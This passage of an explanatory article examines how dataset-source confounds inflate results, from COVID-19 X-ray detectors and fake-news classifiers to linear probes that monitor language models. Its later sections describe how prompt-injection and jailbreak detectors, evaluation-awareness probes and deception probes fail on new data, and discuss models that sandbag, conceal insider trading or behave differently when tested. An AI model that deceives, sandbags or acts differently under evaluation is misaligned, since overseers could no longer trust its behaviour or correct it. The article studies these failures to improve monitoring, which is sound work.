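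A large drop does not always mean the original result came from a shortcut. Some mutations were rare, so their AUCs could change a lot by chance, which may explain some of the values below 0.5. If a real link between tissue and mutation occurs at only one hospital, keeping that hospital's slides in one fold will hide it. The folds were also badly unbalanced for some bowel cancer predictions. For one genetic marker, a single fold held more than three-quarters of the patients, though networks could still predict that marker.

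### COVID-19 detectors on a second collection

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups had built from public X-rays. Their first dataset took its positive cases from a collection of 408 images, mostly figures from scientific papers, and its negative cases from the NIH collection. Their second dataset took both from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 earlier, negative images from one hospital.

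Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second, Spanish dataset. If performance means the AUC's distance above 0.5, losing half would lower a near-perfect AUC to about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Taking both labels from one region had not solved the problem, because each collection still supplied only one label.

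DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop in performance. The first was the size of the network, but simpler models showed the same drop. The second was that the labels differed, since images chosen for scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

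The researchers used saliency maps to find possible cues, then edited the images to test them. The maps often highlighted the left/right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. In one pair of images, one negative for COVID-19 and one positive, swapping the markers multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top, where they usually appeared in COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These individual examples show that the networks could respond strongly to such cues, but not how much of the overall score the cues explain.

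The score that remained on the second dataset may also have come from cues other than the disease. Both datasets were fully confounded and showed the same difference in shoulder position. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from cues that the datasets share.

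Methods that train a model to ignore the data source would not have helped, because they fail when the source and the diagnosis coincide perfectly, as Janizek explained in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school.

Few of the early COVID-19 papers included an external test. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined 61 papers on chest X-rays and CT scans, after excluding 258 that failed a check of their methods and documentation. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Forty-seven papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one the "external" data included both of the model's training datasets. In some papers the comparison group was made up of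 children, so a model could have scored well by recognising age.

### Fake news split by topic

Verma first ran a blind baseline on the fake-news collection, giving a classifier each article's subject field but none of its text. The classifier was right every time, because genuine articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones have one of six others.

Verma then left that field out, trained on genuine political news and fake articles on three subjects, and tested on genuine world news and fake articles on the other three subjects. In another test, Verma split the articles by date. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags).

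| Split | Fake share of test set | F1 | F1 with the original fake share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| By topic | 11.9% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| By date | 11.3% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

For the fourth column, Verma repeatedly drew smaller samples of genuine articles so that fake ones again made up 46.1% of the test set. This recovered 0.136 of the 0.184 that F1 had lost in the split by topic, so about three-quarters of the drop came from the change in class proportions.

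The reason is that precision depends on how common fake articles are. If π is their share of the test set, r is the share of fake articles that the model flags and f is the share of genuine articles that it flags by mistake, then

precision = (π × r) / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

In the split by topic, recall (r) was about 0.95 and the false positive rate (f) was about 0.055. At those rates, precision is 0.70 when 11.9% of the articles are fake and 0.94 when 46.1% are. The model got worse, since f was about 0.006 on the random split, but the fall in F1 makes the change look much larger than it was.

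Average precision changes with class proportions, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of fakes. Verma treats average precision as unaffected by class proportions and relies partly on its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475. AUC and balanced accuracy, which fell from 0.991 to 0.948, are safer comparisons.

An AUC of 0.987 after a change of topic does not show that the model detects falsehood. All the genuine articles in both parts came from Reuters, so a model that recognises the agency's style could still succeed. The split by date also left Reuters articles in both the training and test data. The AUC fell to nearly 0.5 only when Verma used the separate LIAR collection.

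### How to read a drop

A lower score on a new source can have several causes, and most of them have a simple check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The target is rarer or more common | compare AUCs, and match the class proportions |
| The threshold no longer suits the scores | compare the AUC with accuracy or F1 |
| The images are poorer | degrade the original test images in a similar way |
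| The label means something else | relabel both test sets by the same rule |
| The new cases are harder | train a model on the new source |
| The model used a shortcut | remove or swap the suspected cue |

In Verma's split by topic, a bad threshold gave DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, an F1 of only 0.259 despite an AUC of 0.965. The model still ranked most fake articles above genuine ones, but nearly all its scores had moved above the threshold, so it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, but finding it required labels from the new topics. The model's F1 on data from the training topics was 0.9995, so testing on those topics alone would not have revealed the problem.

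Image quality seems unlikely to explain the poor results on waste from Dhaka. When Jahan and colleagues heavily compressed their own test pictures or reduced their resolution, two pretrained models lost only 1.3 to 2.7 points. For mango peel, a more plausible explanation is that the label covers different things in the two collections, where the peel may look different, though the researchers did not test this.

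The pneumonia datasets also differed in how images were labeled. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the NIH labels were stricter. A network that learned one definition would therefore lose some accuracy under the other, even if it used no shortcut.

Training a model on the new source shows what score is attainable there. The drop then has two parts:

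drop = (original score − attainable score) + (attainable score − transferred score)

The first part reflects how hard the new cases are, and the second reflects how much performance the model loses because it was trained on a different source. Zech and colleagues' results allow this comparison in both directions.

| Network | AUC at home | AUC at the other hospital | AUC of a network trained there | Drop | Loss from coming from elsewhere |
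|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, tested on NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| NIH, tested on Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.055 | 0.107 |

The Mount Sinai network's score dropped more than the NIH network's when each was tested at the other site, but it came closer to the attainable score, which is the score of a network trained at the test site. At NIH, it came within 0.033 of the local network's 0.750. The NIH network fell further short of the 0.802 that the local network reached at Mount Sinai. The attainable score can itself be too high if the local network uses a local shortcut, such as Mount Sinai's departments, so the last column does not measure lost illness detection alone. The amount of training data also differed.

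### When the score does not drop

A test on an outside source can be too small to detect a drop in performance. The pneumonia network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH test images and 0.725 on images from Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the true drop could have been about 0.1.

Cleaner labels in the outside set can also hide a drop in performance or even raise the score. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* describes a model whose AUCs were 5% to 11% higher on an outside set than on its own test images. The researchers attributed this to the outside set having more images on which human readers agreed.

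A harder problem is that the same shortcuts may work on the new source. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. A common shortcut is to pick a phrase that appears close to words from the question. For each of five known shortcuts, they compared each model's accuracy on questions the shortcut can solve and questions it cannot. They then ranked the models by how little they relied on shortcuts, and again by their scores on various test sets.

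If outside tests reveal shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. The table gives their rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA | 0.75 or higher for each |
| SQuAD's own test questions | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five outside sets, NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, were therefore much worse than an ordinary test on SQuAD for choosing a model that relies little on shortcuts. Someone who picked the top model on either set could have selected one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

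To see whether the datasets shared shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each outside set. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15% and 16% of their accuracy when the known shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. The same shortcuts must work well on those two datasets, so a model that learned them from SQuAD could still score well there. But TriviaQA was also one of the best sets for ranking the models, so sharing shortcuts does not by itself make a test set useless. The rankings cover only a modest number of models and five known shortcuts.

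Data from different hospitals can contain the same shortcuts because hospitals share working practices. Zech and colleagues note that a pneumonia network could learn to flag images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The network might then do well at every test hospital without using any information from the lungs.

A score that stays steady across sources is more convincing when the positive and negative training examples came from the same source. Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, trained a COVID-19 detector on X-rays from one American hospital group, with positive and negative patients drawn from the same hospitals over the same seven months. The AUC was 0.82 on later patients from that group, and 0.82, 0.81 and 0.79 on collections from Wisconsin, Spain and a multi-hospital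 American archive. With one fixed threshold, the model detected 45% to 52% of infected patients and correctly classified 91% to 95% of uninfected patients across the four tests.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast could predict the COVID-19 label in COVIDx, a popular collection merged from public data, but not in any of three collections with the same names as Zhang and colleagues' external ones. A detector that relied on those two cues would therefore have scored about 0.5 on the external collections.

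Zhang and colleagues' AUC of about 0.8 is also a useful guide to what an X-ray can reveal, and it makes the near-perfect results from merged collections look even less plausible. This AUC may still be somewhat high for ordinary use, because they used another model to remove X-rays without visible abnormalities. The agreement between hospitals also does not rule out that the model relies on cues such as the use of portable scanners.

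## Probes and monitors for language models

The source problem also affects tools for monitoring large language models, such as detectors of malicious prompts or deceptive answers. Many of these tools are small classifiers that use numbers the language model already computes. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model used in several of the studies below, each list has 4,096 numbers.

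A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, d is the length of the list and b is a constant. Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression on labelled examples. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones and use the differences as weights. Researchers often call the list of weights a direction.

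A high probe score shows that the activations contain something that separates the two groups of texts. But researchers often take the "bad" examples from one dataset and the "good" ones from another, such as harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless text from office emails. Texts from the two sources also differ in length, layout, topic and phrasing, and activations can reflect all of these differences.

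### Harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of datasets, one malicious and one harmless. On random splits, the probes were more than 98% accurate for every pair. But within each pair, all the malicious examples came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from the other, so the probes could have reached this accuracy by recognising the dataset.

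The researchers then tested probes from seven language models on three new datasets. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, but only 0% to 31% and 0.4% to 43% of the malicious prompts in the other two. Phrasing may explain part of this failure, because one of the malicious training sets consists of questions and the harmless training set consists of instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat instructions as harmless. Each new dataset has only one label, so these figures don't show whether the probes still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones.

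In a more direct test, a language model replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar and length. It then rephrased the harmless versions. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly for AdvBench, one of the malicious datasets.

| Language model | Harmful originals | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
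| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts as malicious when the phrasing stayed the same, and far fewer after rephrasing. This is strong evidence that they relied on phrasing, though they may also have responded to harmful content. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test that.

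Wang and colleagues also found that simple word-counting classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the random splits. These classifiers are not a blind baseline, because the words of a prompt can reveal that it is harmful. But single words can also mislead, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

### Leaving out whole datasets

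A probe trained on many datasets might have to learn something more general than the differences between two of them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of which were malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads, and attempts to extract secret information.

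Fomin merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17 for the main test. Six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six contained both. Identifying the dataset is therefore enough to label every prompt in 11 of the 17.

The table compares AUCs from random splits with those from leave-one-source-out tests, in which each dataset in turn stayed out of training.

| Language model | Random splits | Whole datasets left out |
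|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded AUCs for the smallest model imply nearly 17. The datasets' official test sets would not have revealed the problem. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on them because they came from the same sources as its training data.

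The lower AUCs come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, since an AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one label. Those scores may not be comparable, because the best threshold for separating malicious from harmless prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Pooling could therefore explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because AUCs calculated within the six datasets with both labels ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

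Accuracy at a fixed threshold also varied widely. The table shows the Llama probe's results on the six datasets with official test sets. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | both | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | malicious only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | both | 95.8% | 77.8% |
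| enron | harmless only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | both | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | both | 97.9% | 96.7% |

How well the probe worked on a new dataset also depended on the language model. On one dataset of hidden instructions, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

The probes can be useful despite these drops. The Llama probe caught 60% of the instructions hidden in documents, even though it was not trained on the datasets they came from, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 3% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 27% at the same false-alarm rate. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 64%.

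In Fomin's source-prediction test, a classifier also identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random among the 18 datasets. Because the datasets differed in size, a fairer baseline is always choosing the largest, which would be right about 14% of the time. Some datasets were easy to recognise. For example, every prompt in mosscap came with the same instruction to guard a secret password.

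### A score for features that depend on one dataset

The 96.6% figure comes from a different representation of the activations, produced by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time. Researchers use these features because many seem to correspond to a recognisable idea, such as role-play or a foreign language.

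To find features that might be shortcuts, Fomin trained a probe on them and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe, its retention score is

r_j = minimum over i of [ w_j (without dataset i) / w_j ]

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
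|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 / 1.0 = 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.20 |

Feature 1 gets most of its weight from dataset C. Feature 2 has a similar weight whichever dataset is missing. Feature 3 counts towards "malicious" when all the datasets are included, but towards "harmless" when dataset B is left out.

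Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and for Llama it rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Of Llama's 14 shortcut features, six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Someone who checked only how well each feature separated the labels would probably have trusted these six, but one of them kept just 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

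A feature can have a low retention score without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out. A shortcut can also score high if it detects a quirk shared by several malicious datasets, because it will keep its weight whichever one is left out. Fomin found that features with retention above 0.5 separated the labels better on average and were active more evenly across datasets, which gives the score some support.

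### Why the obvious fixes failed

If the probes fail on new datasets because they rely on these features, removing the features should help. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC across the mixed datasets changed from 0.867 to 0.866. The probes could apparently use the remaining features instead, just as a classifier can identify a hospital by either its marker or the typical brightness of its images. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the failure on new datasets.

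Single-label datasets are another possible cause of the accuracy gap between random splits and leaving out the whole dataset. Fomin concludes that they do not drive the gap, because accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. The average gap across five of the six mixed datasets was 12.5 points, and including the sixth, which is 95% malicious, raises it to 41.1. But the conclusion would follow only if Fomin had also trained probes without the single-label datasets, because a shortcut learned from single-label data can cause mistakes on mixed data. The datasets may also define "malicious" differently. One of them, for instance, includes attempts to elicit political bias.

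Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in overall accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalising features that reveal the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
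| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset, raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to carry information about malicious content as well, which makes the problem hard to fix. This overlap is unsurprising because the dataset's name alone determines the label in 11 of 17 cases.

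Fomin did only a reasonable amount of tuning on the remedies, so better versions may exist. The leave-one-source-out scores may also be slightly too high, because some harmless prompts appear in more than one dataset.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results may not show how it will behave with real users. Asking a model whether it is being tested could suggest the answer, so several groups have looked for signs of this awareness in the model's activations.

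The criticisms below are about probes as evidence of evaluation awareness. They don't show that models lack it, and some of the evidence for it doesn't involve probes. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, leading models sorted transcripts into tests and real use with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair included a question about whether the model was being tested, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. They then applied the probe to a dataset of test prompts and ordinary user requests.

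| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not just spurious correlations. But the baselines cover only two superficial cues. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a word-counting classifier on the same dataset and got an AUC of 0.993. The test prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests, so words like "choice" and "choices" predicted the label.

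The comparison shows that a direction could score well by responding to the format of the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe mistook some real users' maths questions for tests. The comparison doesn't show that word counting works better than the probe, because only the word-counting classifier was trained on labelled prompts from this dataset.

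### Separating format from context

Devbunova separated the two explanations by varying the purpose and format of prompts independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four groups of prompts:

| | From tests | From ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from three standard benchmarks | user requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
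| **Free-form** | opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning | user requests as written |

Researchers usually train probes only on the top-left and bottom-right groups, where format and purpose coincide. Devbunova trained one probe this way, using prompts of matched length, and a second on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
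|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe relied on format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output.

Devbunova argues that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt. The evidence for this is much weaker, because each source still supplied only one label. All the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and all the free-form test prompts came from one dialogue dataset. The probe was also trained and evaluated on prompts from the same sources, so it could have succeeded by recognising their typical subjects. When Devbunova applied it to two safety benchmarks, it classified every prompt as ordinary use, although a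 general detector of tests should have flagged at least some of them.

### How much depends on the prompt wording

Researchers also have to choose how to word the prompts that define a probe, and published studies typically use one wording. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, then applied all 36 pairs to the same tasks. For each pair, Noël built a probe by subtracting average activations and scored it by how far its AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer.

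Two earlier studies disagreed about whether these scores rise or fall with model size. Noël got both results from four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, by changing the wording. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15.

Chance can easily affect correlations across four models. But when Noël split the test prompts in half, the wordings that gave a rising trend on one half tended to do so on the other (corrected correlation 0.874), so the trends did not come from a chance selection of test prompts. Two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

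Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A much larger part came from the way each wording ranked the models differently. Noël expressed the reliability of a comparison between models as

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mp/n + V_r/(kn))

Here V_m is the variance due to real differences between models, V_mw is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, V_mp is the same for test prompts, and V_r is the remaining variance. The number of wordings is k and the number of blocks of test prompts is n. With one of each, reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because V_mw would still be divided by one. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, short of the conventional target of 0.80. If models really differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine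 wordings would be enough to reach that target.

Noël also tested how well a meaningless probe could score. Using one study's published prompt pairs, Noël randomly swapped which half of each pair counted as positive before calculating the direction. These probes averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. Choosing the best of many layers raises even a meaningless direction's score. Noël could apply only one check to the other study, a correction for the choice of layer. The correlation between score and model size held up, falling from 0.600 to 0.561.

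In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In each of six language models, the probe separated real user conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC was below 0.5.

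Matching the training pairs stops the probe from learning differences in topic or style. But the test prompts were not matched, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differed in topic, style and length. They think these differences are unlikely to explain the result. However, mentioning an evaluator might change the activations in some of the same ways as a formal question does, and the probe would then respond to formal questions too. Testing the probe on matched pairs as well would address this.

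They also checked whether the probe's scores agreed with what the models wrote. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness, and at least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. However, adding the probe's direction to the activations during writing raised the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three models. The direction can influence what a model writes about tests, even though the probe's score poorly predicts whether an unaltered model will mention them.

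### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Deception probes have similar problems on new data, but there is better evidence that the activations contain a usable signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Two involved concealing insider trading and the third sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task.

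| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Probe using selected directions | Probe using the best directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | little change | little change |
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

For the last two columns, Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most and limited the probe to a few of them. For the second-to-last column, they gave a language model examples for each direction, with no data from the new datasets, and had it select the directions that seemed to describe deception in general. For the last column, they chose the directions using labelled examples from the new dataset, so those AUCs are an upper limit and not a fair test.

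The improvement on the insider-trading reports is a success for this approach, although the study covers only one language model and one training dataset. Probes trained directly on the new datasets had AUCs of 0.869 to 0.950, and Yoo and Skapars conclude that the ordinary probe missed information that was present. But some of that information may be shortcuts specific to the new datasets.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, so these probes did not depend on a single subject.

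The probes did badly in two other settings, with AUCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The researchers paired each of these cases with one in which the model kept its answer. Both cases had the same question and user biography, so the probe could not use these to tell the cases apart. In the other setting, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected response.

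A probe trained on all the settings together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general representation of truth that the narrower probes did not detect. But the joint probe was tested on a random split of the same datasets, so it could also be combining cues specific to each dataset. Leaving one setting out of training at a time and testing on it would better show whether the probe works on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

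Some newer work does test this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores lie-detection probes on up to three kinds of lie absent from their training data, though only one of its four language models has examples of all three. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes built from prompts about different types of deception. Some pairs of probes gave unrelated scores and others gave opposite scores, so the choice of prompt matters here too.

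### True and false answers under the same prompt

A model's instructions can also act as a data source. If every lie in the data follows an instruction to deceive, a probe can succeed by recognising the instruction. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this with 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

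They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt revealed the label. They then removed this cue by placing both the true and the false answer under the character's prompt. A further test used simple questions with a required format, such as square brackets, where the wrong answer followed the format and the right one did not. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

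| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Only the wrong answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

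The first four probes perform about equally well in the first column, but two of them fall below chance in the second. There, a true answer goes against the character's prompt, so a probe that detects obedience instead of truth ranks false answers above true ones. The fourth probe shows that matching prompts in training is not enough. It does well in the second column but has the lowest AUC in the third, perhaps because its training data never separated truth from following instructions.

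The new probe's training data did separate them, because it included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and von Klinski and colleagues labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. The probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 with the character prompts is more impressive, because it had not trained on any characters. Its AUC was at least 0.900 in both character tests on all three language models.

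Whether a probe's output counts as an error here depends on what the probe is for. The researchers call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Under that definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying. A probe that classifies the answer as honest has failed to detect a falsehood, but it may correctly indicate that the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

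The new probe may also rely on cues that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the format test and two similar tests for other suspected cues. When the true and false answers came from the same character prompt, its AUC was 0.171, so it must have used a cue that those three tests did not cover.
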